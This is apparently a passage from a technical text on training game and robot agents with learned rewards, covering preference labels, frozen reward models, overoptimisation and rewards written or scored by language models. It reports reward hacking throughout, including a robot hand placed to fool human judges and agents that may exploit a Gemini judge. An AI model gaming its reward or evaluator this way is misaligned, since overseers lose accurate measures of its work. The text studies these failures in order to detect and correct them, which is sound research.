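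The judges' shaping also helped in a simulated robot task, where the researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. The contractors' labels worked better than labels generated from the hand-written reward, even though that reward also had a bonus for staying upright.

Christiano and colleagues also used Enduro to test a goal that the game's score doesn't measure. With about 1,300 labels, they trained an agent to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It did so for much of the race, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. They supplied the labels themselves and did not write a reward by hand for comparison, although a program with access to the cars' positions could probably have measured whether they were level.

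These agents all started from random weights. An agent that had already learned by imitation to overtake would earn points in Enduro from the start, so human shaping would probably help it less.

### Comparisons from recent years

In recent experiments, the learned reward has more often performed better, especially when the hand-written reward is rare or badly shaped. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward on four short Minecraft tasks. A vision-language model looked at pairs of screenshots and chose the one closer to the goal, and the researchers fitted reward models to its choices. They then compared agents trained on these models with agents trained on either a dense hand-written reward, given often, or a sparse one, given rarely.

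| Task | Dense hand-written reward | Sparse hand-written reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 38% | 37% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 58% | 15% | 52% |

Only the result for milking a cow clearly favours the learned reward over the dense one. The figures come from three training runs per method, and the standard errors for the dense reward reach 25 percentage points for shearing and 33 for hunting. On six simpler control and robotics tasks, all three rewards led to perfect success, so those tasks can't show which reward is better.

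Part of the learned reward came from a network that compared the current screenshot with an earlier one and returned 1 for progress, −1 for regress and 0 for uncertain cases. Chen and colleagues tested this comparison method separately in a small world where the agent had to keep moving clockwise round a ring. A reward model that scored each position failed because no set of scores can rise all the way round a ring, but the comparison network could reward every clockwise step. If the Playhouse reward's utility depended only on position, it would have had trouble with this task too, because its rewards over a full lap would add up to zero. Encouraging repeated laps requires a reward that doesn't cancel out over a loop, but such a reward also lets an agent collect reward from loops the designer didn't want.

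The effect of a rare reward is clearer in NetHack. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) trained agents on the game score and on three goals that give no reward until the agent succeeds, such as finding the staircase on the fourth level. With only the hand-written reward, agents did reasonably well on the score but failed completely at the three goals. They succeeded at those goals when they also received a reward learned from a language model's judgments of the game's messages. These tests added the learned reward to the game's own reward, so they don't show that the learned reward would work alone.

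Neither experiment used human judges. Ji and Chen's did, and the learned reward outperformed a hand-written one in two of three games. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, people often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, which a simulated judge working from the return would not do. Still, agents trained on the human ratings performed nearly the same as agents trained on simulated ones.

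### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they also trained Atari agents on reward models that received all their labels at the start. These frozen models had 5,000 labels instead of the usual 5,500, so the main difference was when the labels arrived.

The agents with frozen reward models did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They repeated the same returns in rallies that could go on indefinitely.

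Human error cannot explain this, because the labels came from the program that compared scores. The reward model had learned only part of the game and was of little use once the agent stopped missing the ball. An unskilled Pong player misses constantly and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for.

The frozen reward model in Bleeding Edge did not have this problem, because its labels came from an imitation-trained agent whose runs already included successes and failures.

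In their standard Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues collected the first 500 labels on clips from the untrained agent, then gradually reduced the labelling rate. They trained the reward model on only the most recent 3,000 labels so that older clips would not outweigh those showing the agent's new behaviour.

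## How agents exploit a learned reward, and how to catch it

The Pong agents that rallied forever had learned a way of playing for which their frozen reward model had few useful training labels. Other agents trained on learned rewards have the same problem, because reinforcement learning searches for behavior that scores highly, and some of a reward model's highest scores are mistakes.

### How an exploit develops

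Developers train a reward model on labelled clips of earlier policies, usually starting with the imitation-trained one. The labels keep the model's errors small on similar clips but barely constrain its scores on unfamiliar behaviour, so some of those scores are too low and others too high.

When the reward model underrates good behaviour, the harm is limited because training makes that behaviour rarer and the agent misses an opportunity. Bad behaviour that the model overrates becomes more frequent. The agent then produces many variations of it, and training favours whichever one the model overrates most. As the agent's behaviour moves further from the clips that judges labelled, the model's errors tend to grow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for language models, whose training pushes them towards outputs that the evaluator's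 training data barely covered.

Suppose the imitation-trained Courier agent stands still by the gate in one run out of a thousand. The reward model wrongly gives these runs 0.95 and correctly gives all the others 0.9. The error would barely show in a test on the agent's ordinary runs. But with a KL penalty and a β of 0.005, the exp(R/β) weighting multiplies the odds of standing still by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its share of runs rises from 0.1% to about 96%, so the reward model is wrong about nearly all of the new agent's runs.

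*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this kind of error in a small two-room world where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The agents that supplied the clips spent most of their time there, so the labels contained little information about the outer room. Some of the resulting networks gave places in the outer room a higher reward than anywhere in the inner one. When the researchers trained new agents on these networks, some did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

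An error in a hand-written reward, such as the one behind VPT's phantom crafting table, is in code that anyone can read and stays the same until someone changes it. A reward model's errors can change whenever developers refit the network, and another network trained on the same labels may have different ones. The designer has to find a reward model's errors through the behaviour they produce, but new labels can correct them without anyone working out what the rule should have been.

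An agent's good behaviour is also weak evidence that its reward model is sound. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks trained to predict known rewards in small grid worlds and Atari games. The networks relied on misleading cues. Adding an extra goal to one world distorted a network's output, but the agent trained on that output still performed well. In another altered world, the learned reward favoured going to an object that destroys the goal, which would have earned no true reward.

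### The frozen reward model test

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens to a good reward model when it stops receiving new labels. They used nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Unlike the Atari agents of 2017, their agents first learned to imitate an expert, from three to nine recorded episodes of each game.

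The imitation-trained agent then played, and a judge compared pairs of 1.7-second clips. The full schedule had 500 labels at the start and another 6,300 at a decreasing rate over 50 million steps of play. Other schedules had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. After every 100,000 steps, the researchers picked new clips at random and later refitted the reward model to all the labels so far. In most runs, the judge was a program that compared the true game scores. The agent never received the score, but the researchers could use it to measure progress.

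When labels arrived throughout training, the agents beat imitation learning in seven of the nine games and outplayed humans in Pong and Enduro. The recordings were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress. In seven games, the same algorithm did better when trained on the real score than on the learned reward. In Hero, it reached 106,000 points instead of 35,000. That comparison favours the score because the agent received it at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of its play.

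The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though the reward model had already received all its labels and guided one agent to good play. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. As training continued in these games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

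The most likely reason is that the original agent had trained on a series of reward models. Whenever it began to exploit one, some of the clips selected for labelling showed the exploit, and the next model gave them a lower score. The final model contained corrections for the exploits this agent had found, but a new agent explored differently and found others that nobody had corrected. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary exploits while labels were still arriving, especially when some labels were wrong, but hacking persisted only when the labels stopped.

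The timing of the predicted rewards made some reward models easier to exploit. The researchers found that predicted reward generally matched true reward better over stretches of 1,000 steps than over stretches of 25. In Courier, a reward model might spread the reward for a delivery over the two seconds before the parcel changes hands. The totals for complete deliveries would be right, but an agent could repeatedly collect part of the reward by walking up to the lighthouse door and backing away.

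McKinney and colleagues repeated the frozen test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of labels the same. Longer training produced a better original agent but a reward model that was worse at training new agents. The researchers suspect that most of the labelled clips then showed good running, so the reward model had learned little about how to get from bad running to good.

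If the original agent plays well, the designer can ship it and discard the reward model. The frozen test matters when a studio wants to reuse the model, perhaps for a new character or after an update to the game. The test is also a warning to anyone who collects labels once and then trains for a long time, though the collapse in three games out of nine doesn't mean that every frozen model will fail, and the one in Bleeding Edge worked.

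### When the labels are wrong

Unlike a program that labels clips from the game score, people sometimes misjudge them. Ibarz and colleagues also ran their experiment with human contractors, whose labels arrived about every six hours. Human labels worked better than the program's in Beamrider, about as well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The contractors seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agents in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere, even though human judgments had helped the earlier Enduro agents to start overtaking. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about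 scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart.

Random mistakes were a smaller problem. The researchers estimated that 5% to 10% of the human labels were wrong. When they added errors at that rate to the program's labels, the agents' performance fell only a little in most games, but it fell a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

A judge can also misread what is on the screen. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the 2017 preference experiments in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People compared clips filmed from a single viewpoint, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

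In this case the reward model may have predicted the judges' choices perfectly. More labels from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the trick, so the team had to change what the judges saw. In a game, developers might add a second camera angle or display the objects the agent is carrying. Similar tricks can fool a vision-language model that judges video.

### The overoptimisation curve

If training continues against an imperfect reward model, the true reward often rises for a while and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels, and then trained language models against the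 smaller reward models.

They found that the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, and log is the natural logarithm. R is the gain over the starting policy. The coefficient α describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the errors pull it down. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

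The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0

log d = α/β − 1

d = exp(α/β − 1)

For a positive β, the slope falls as d grows, so this point is a maximum. The gain there is β times the value of d at the peak. The gain returns to zero when log d reaches α/β. At that point, d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

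With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at exp(1.5), or about 4.48:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 14 | 196 | −0.78 |

The learned reward keeps rising down the whole table. A developer who watched only that curve would have no reason to stop at 4.48.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. A model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, because that was true of every answer in its training data. Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting runs with a high learned reward then selects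 partly for lucky noise, so true reward rises on average by only half a point for each point of predicted gain, but it never falls.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09. Because the peak is so sensitive to β, coefficients from one project are of little use in another. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. That threshold comes from Gao and colleagues' broad mix of language tasks, whereas in Bleeding Edge about 100 comparisons were enough to recognise a jump pad.

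The KL values don't transfer to games either, because the divergence for a complete run is the sum over all its actions. VPT took 12,000 actions in ten minutes, so an average divergence of 0.01 per action would give a KL divergence of 120 for the run. A language model's answer usually involves far fewer choices.

### Later tests of the curve

Methods that train no separate reward model can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes fitting the same curve to language models trained with DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Correcting for the models' tendency to write long answers did not remove the overoptimisation.

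In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, using rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This overoptimisation was less likely when the training reward was similar to the true one.

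Their geometric explanation is that an agent can usually improve both the training reward and the true reward at first, because many changes to a poor policy help with either. Eventually the agent reaches a limit of what the world allows, such as not being able to be in two places at once. It can then increase the training reward further only by giving up something that the true reward may depend on.

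Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of labels can take a policy. In their simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many labels raise log M by only 2.3, so collecting more labels of the same kind soon brings diminishing returns.

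The researchers tested this with 600 to 300,000 labels from a large reward model. For their smallest learned model, a formula based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for one proportional to M. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training a new policy. They also chose all the pairs in advance, so the result doesn't apply to labels collected on an agent's latest behaviour, which can be much more informative.

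None of these researchers fitted the curve to an agent playing a video game. The Atari runs with a frozen reward model show a similar collapse, but Ibarz and colleagues did not measure it against KL divergence. A game developer may see a peak too, but has to measure to find it.

### Detecting an exploit during training

Ibarz and colleagues could see the collapse because they had the game score, a measure of success that played no part in the frozen test's training. Designers often choose a learned reward because no script captures their whole goal, but a script for part of it is still useful. Counting deliveries in Courier doesn't measure whether the agent was considerate, but it will reveal an agent that stands by the gate. To judge the rest of the goal, people who did not label the training data can compare the current agent's runs with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which.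 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends judging the final system on separate human judgments instead of its reward-model score.

The test needs enough runs. If the success rate falls from 60% to 50%, 200 runs at each checkpoint will usually reveal it, because the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points. With 50 runs it is about 10 points, as large as the fall. An independent measure can also miss the same failures as the reward. Independent evaluators watching the robot hand from the original camera would still have approved of it. If developers keep choosing checkpoints by the same measure, they gradually fit the agent to it, so they should save some test situations for the end.

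Developers should plot this measure alongside the learned reward throughout training:

| Learned reward | Independent measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continue, and keep sampling videos |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Likely exploit: watch the highest-scored runs |
| Flat | Flat | Whether the agent ever produces better behaviour to reinforce |
| Falling | Rising | Whether the reward model penalises something good, or its scale has changed |

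The scale of a learned reward can change whenever the reward model is updated, so Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the model's output every 100,000 steps. Scoring the same 50 stored runs with every version of the model shows how much of a rise in reward comes from the agent and how much from the new model.

Reviewers can tell from the curves that something is wrong, but they need videos to see what it is. As with a script, they need to watch both the highest-scored runs and a random sample. If an exploit appears in 1% of runs, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time, but a reviewer who watches the top ten will probably see it if the reward model gives those runs its highest scores. An exploit that adds a little reward to every run won't stand out among the highest-scored runs. No experiment described here compared the two ways of choosing videos.

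### Correcting the reward model with new labels

Once reviewers have found an exploit, judges should compare runs that use it with good runs. These comparisons change the reward model's scores much more than comparisons between two exploiting runs, because the labels contradict the higher scores the model gives to runs that use the exploit.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used this kind of pairing to correct flawed hand-written rewards. They compared runs from the policy that maximised the current reward with runs from a trusted reference policy. When a preference label contradicts the current reward's ranking of two runs, their method can lower the score of the worse run or raise that of the better one, and it favours the first. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed far fewer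 preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The labels were simulated, so human mistakes might reduce this advantage.

The best evidence for continuing to collect labels is still the Atari experiment, in which exploits persisted only after the labels stopped. Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random, which was enough because successful exploits soon became common. Selecting clips on which several reward models disagreed worked no better than random selection in their experiment, and it made performance worse in some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. The full schedule takes about nine hours of labeling at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume.

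Gao and colleagues extended their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the invented coefficients, a single reward model gives a gain of 1.35 at a distance of 8. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 2 give a gain of 1.45 per round, or about 5.8 in total. The formula assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and the gain can't keep growing as the rounds get shorter.

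New labels don't help if the judges repeat the mistake, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge. Wang and colleagues also warn that a policy and its evaluator can come to share blind spots as each adapts to the other. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good play may be a poor guide for a new agent, so developers shouldn't train only on recent labels, which is what Christiano and colleagues did. A designer who may have to restart training should keep some clips of the starting policy in the training data.

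### Limiting how far an exploit can go

Evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty does more than slow the agent down. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that other training settings might give different results.

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success by penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. In practice, this requires training another network to distinguish the agent's experience from the starting policy's. In their theory, the penalty should be stronger when the learned and true rewards agree less closely on the starting policy's behaviour. Neither kind of penalty removes an exploit that the starting policy already uses often.

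A reward-model ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, whose scores are usually averaged. It helps when the models overrate different things. In the world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues averaged five models, and every new agent then did at least as well as the one that had supplied the clips. Averaging five models makes the typical error 55% smaller if their errors are independent, but only 8% smaller if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Models trained on the same labels are likely to share many errors, and if the judges were fooled, all five models will learn the same wrong preference. According to the title of a 2023 paper on language models by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

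Early stopping means ending training, or returning to an earlier checkpoint, before the true reward falls too far. Karwowski and colleagues designed a rule that is guaranteed to stop training before any fall, provided the learned and true rewards differ by no more than an assumed limit. In their small worlds, the rule prevented every fall but gave up 10% to 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it stopped as soon as a fall became possible.

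Few game developers could calculate such a limit, but they can save checkpoints, test each with the independent measure and keep the best. This protects the progress already made but does not fix the reward model. A single bad result may be chance, so it is worth repeating the test before stopping. If judges are still available, they should label the new behaviour before anyone ends the run, because some exploits in the Atari experiment disappeared once the reward model was updated.

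## Using language and vision models to write or give the reward

Large pretrained models can now do much of the work of correcting a reward, whether that means editing rules or comparing clips. A language model can write the code for an external reward or adjust its weights. The agent then trains on an ordinary program, and developers need the language model again only if the rules have to change. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can instead score the agent's play directly. It serves as a learned reward model, although its developers trained it on general data rather than on judgments of one game.

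### Writing a reward for Gran Turismo

Sony's agent GT Sophy has beaten top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its reward, which reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined over time, now has eight parts, including one meant to identify which car caused a collision. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could design a reward from one sentence. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept the goal vague so that their own ideas about a good reward would not influence the result.

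The language model, GPT-4o, did not get the game's code. It got a commented list of the quantities that a reward could read, such as each car's position and speed. Each round then had five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward programs, each a weighted sum of simple parts. The system runs them on random game states and sends any that crash back for correction.
2. A filter keeps the five programs that agree best with the preferences collected in earlier rounds.
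3. The system trains one agent on each program for a fifth of GT Sophy's usual training time.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watches the top agent and writes comments. GPT-4o receives them in the next round, along with that agent's reward code and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training.

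After four rounds, the researchers trained a new agent on the final reward for the full training time. They repeated the whole procedure ten times, always with the same car and track.

Ma and colleagues started each agent last in a field of 20. Sportsmanship is hard to measure, so they recorded how long the agent touched other cars and how long it was off the course. They set limits at the worst values from five training runs of GT Sophy and counted any agent that exceeded them as finishing last. This favours GT Sophy in the comparison, because the limits come from its own runs and it therefore always passes.

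| Version | Agents within both limits | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent averaged 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for an expert human player. It was the best of ten repeats, most of which did not beat GT Sophy. The procedure can therefore match years of expert work on one track, but a studio that ran it once would be more likely to get a well-behaved agent than one that beats GT Sophy.

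The human comments mattered most for good behaviour. Without them, seven of the ten final agents touched other cars or left the course too much. Writing a few comments is far less work than designing a reward, but these came from a researcher on the project, who knew what kind of comment would help.

The filter probably contributed little to the advantage over training one agent per round, which more likely came from having five agents to choose from. The filter scores each program by the number of stored preferences it agrees with minus the number it contradicts, divided by the total. Each round added only ten preferences, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last. When the researchers tested it afterwards, it needed about 100 to predict the judge's later choices clearly better than chance.

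That choice depended on GPT-4.1. Ten people who knew the game compared some of the same pairs using only the video, and agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.1% of the time when it had both the video and a record of the game's data, 71.5% with the data alone, and 63.0% with the video alone. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, was thus a decent judge of racing mainly because it had the game's data, which a judge that sees only the screen would lack.

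Training the candidates takes a lot of time and hardware. A full GT Sophy run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, each short run takes two days, and 20 short runs plus a full one take 50 days of machine time, or 18 days if five agents train at once.

The procedure may be easier to justify for a new behaviour. Ma and colleagues also asked for an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible. They judged one run of the procedure to be enough for each. No expert had to work out how to measure drifting.

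### Tuning only the weights

All 200 of the generated Gran Turismo rewards that the researchers analysed rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track. By adjusting the weights of these terms, the researchers could make most of the rewards correlate almost perfectly with the best one. They then retrained agents on two of the adjusted rewards. The agents finished in better positions with both, but collided more often with one, so a nearly perfect correlation did not guarantee the same behaviour.

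If the weights matter this much, a designer could write the parts of the reward and leave only the weights to a language model. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) tried this at Electronic Arts in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*. The reward in their simple racing game had four parts: speed, a penalty for leaving the road, the car's position across the road, and its alignment with the track. The goal was to drive as fast as possible without leaving the track.

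OpenAI's o3 model proposed a set of reward weights, and the researchers trained five agents with them from different random starting points. They then gave o3 a summary of the results, such as the success rate and average speed, and asked for new weights. A human expert also chose weights using the same summaries, and neither o3 nor the expert could watch the agents drive.

| Feedback rounds | Success with the model's weights | Success with the expert's weights |
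|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model found usable weights after one round, while the expert needed two or three but eventually did better. Their best agents completed laps in almost the same time. The expert's collapse in the last round does not count against the expert, because a designer would keep the weights from the round before.

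It does show how sensitive the results were to the reward. The expert had doubled the penalty for leaving the road from 50 to 100 and changed nothing else. About half of all attempts then ran out of time, presumably because many agents had learned to drive slowly to avoid the penalty. The published mean and spread fit only one set of results: three of the five agents never completed a lap, one completed 15 of 50, and one completed all 50. The same reward weights can therefore produce an agent that finishes every lap or one that finishes none, depending on chance in training. With five agents per set of weights, the gap between 80% and 94% may also be partly due to chance.

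Afonso and colleagues see maintenance as the main use of this method. When a studio changes a track or the way cars handle, the old reward weights may stop working, and a language model can retune them without an expert. However, the model can correct only what the summary measures. If the agents had begun to weave from side to side, the summary would not have shown it.

### When agents exploit generated code

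Agents exploit a reward written by a language model much as they exploit one written by a person. In Gran Turismo, some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so Ma and colleagues measured time off the course as well as collisions.

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two exploits in an earlier Minecraft experiment and how they were repaired. GPT-4 wrote a reward for finding diamond ore underground, which was used to further train an agent that had first learned by imitation. One exploit was that the agent walked back and forth, because the reward encouraged movement. Given a second prompt, GPT-4 identified this problem from the failed runs, and the code was changed to reward reaching places the agent had not visited before.

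The agent also kept dying in lava, so the model added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then looked at the ceiling or the floor, which kept lava out of view but prevented it from exploring. The next version restricted the camera angle, and the agent learned to turn left or right and keep searching. Its final success rate was 45.2%, up from 38.9% after imitation, and it escaped lava 70% of the time instead of 47%.

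Li and colleagues also trained the same starting agent on a reward from MineCLIP, a model that scores how well images of the game match a written description of the task. This compares a reward that a model writes with a reward that a model gives:

| Task | Starting agent | MineCLIP's scores | GPT-4's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find diamond ore | 38.9% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
| Approach a tree | 2.5% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
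| Approach a cow | 22.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |

The generated code won all three, but it had the advantage of reading the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, while MineCLIP had only images. Underground, where tunnels look much alike, MineCLIP's scores hardly varied. Today's vision-language models are far stronger, so the result is better evidence that reading the game's state helps than that written rewards are better in general.

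### SIMA 2: scripts first, then a judge

Google DeepMind used both kinds of reward to train *SIMA 2*. The main RL stage relied on scripted checks, and some tasks added shaped rewards to make the agent follow instructions more closely.

Commercial games rarely give outside programs access to their internal state, so DeepMind's automatic tests in these games checked the text on the screen, the colours of pixels and the agent's key presses. Such a test can wrongly pass if the right text appears by accident, for instance while the agent is flicking through menus. To prevent this, DeepMind required the text to stay on the screen for several seconds. For some tasks, it also limited how much the agent could do after finishing, so that the agent had to recognise that it was done.

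These programs take time to write and cover only what appears on screen. To test whether the agent could keep learning without them, DeepMind put it in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. One Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts using the rubric that DeepMind had adjusted to human preferences. The rubric covered both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 out of 100 counted as success.

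In one experiment, DeepMind left out the task proposer and used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop. The original agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of attempts, scoring and training, the agent succeeded on all of them and scored higher on average than recordings of experienced players.

Those figures come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so they would have risen whether the agent learned to play better or only learned what makes Gemini give a high score. The comparison with human players has the same problem. The agent may have taken fewer unnecessary steps than people do, or it may have found ways of moving and looking around that the judge overrates. Basing the rubric on human preferences reduces this risk, but those preferences came from a small set of recordings.

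DeepMind reported the results on the fixed tasks only as Gemini's scores. It could have checked those scores independently with the screen-reading tests for ASKA that it had used to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor.

Better evidence comes from ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings a player needs before the first villager arrives. DeepMind tested an agent that had practised tasks proposed by Gemini. Following a person's instructions, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. A shelter exists only if the game registers it, so the agent could not have reached this point merely by getting high scores from a judge.

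This makes it likely that training on Gemini's scores taught the agent real skills. It does not confirm the perfect result on the fixed tasks, because the agent had trained on different tasks and the technology tree mostly tests gathering, crafting and building. The person giving instructions may also have helped by choosing sensible next steps. DeepMind did not train another agent in ASKA on scripted rewards, so the experiment cannot show which kind of reward would have worked better there.

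A judge is the only practical choice in some settings, such as worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces interactive video from a description. These worlds have no inventory or list of objects for a script to read. DeepMind repeated the experiment in them, and the agent practised finding things in city scenes, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

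### A judge that rewarded failure

Training can fail when the model that gives the reward is wrong. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, a vision-language model received the images so far and returned 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 if not. The reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task.

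The judge produced many false positives, often reporting success as soon as the robot had picked something up. On another task, putting a can in a bin, it recognised every success but also marked as successful 26.1% of clips in which the robot had not finished.

That error rate does more damage when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its runs and the judge makes errors at the same rate as before. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge rewards all 20 successes and about 256 of the 980 failures. Only 7% of the rewards go to successes, so training mostly reinforces failed runs.

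The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's network unchanged and rewrites its instruction. It needs a few demonstrations in which a person, or a script in simulation, has marked when the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one step later each time, so that one recording provides many examples of unfinished work. A second vision-language model looks at clips the judge got wrong and proposes a better instruction. The method keeps the new instruction if it improves this score:

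score = TNR + 0.01 · TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The factor of 0.01 gives far more weight to avoiding false positives, the more harmful error, than to recognising every success.

Under this weighting, a perfect judge scores 1.01, but an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00. Once the search finds such an instruction, it rarely moves on to a better one, so the researchers ran ten searches for each task and kept the best result.

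On the can task, three demonstrations reduced the false positive rate from 26.1% to zero. The judge also recognised fewer of the finished clips, 68.8%, down from 100%. For the agent with a 2% success rate, about 14 runs in 1,000 would now earn a reward, all of them real successes.

These rates probably overstate how well the new instruction works, because they come from the same clips that the search used. The clips also show only the early stages of good attempts, and none of the strange behaviour that an agent may discover when the judge provides its reward.

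The training results are more convincing because the researchers measured them by the true success rate. Robots trained with the rewritten instructions did better on most tasks than those trained with the original ones, and on some they came close to robots trained on the true reward. In a test where a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did as well as a hand-written check of the gripper's position. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction, though the researchers ran each version of the test only three times.

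### Game agents trained on such judges in 2026

VLM-AR3L, a recent example from games, trained Minecraft agents with smaller reward models fitted to the choices of a large model acting as judge. The large model therefore did not have to evaluate all of the training.

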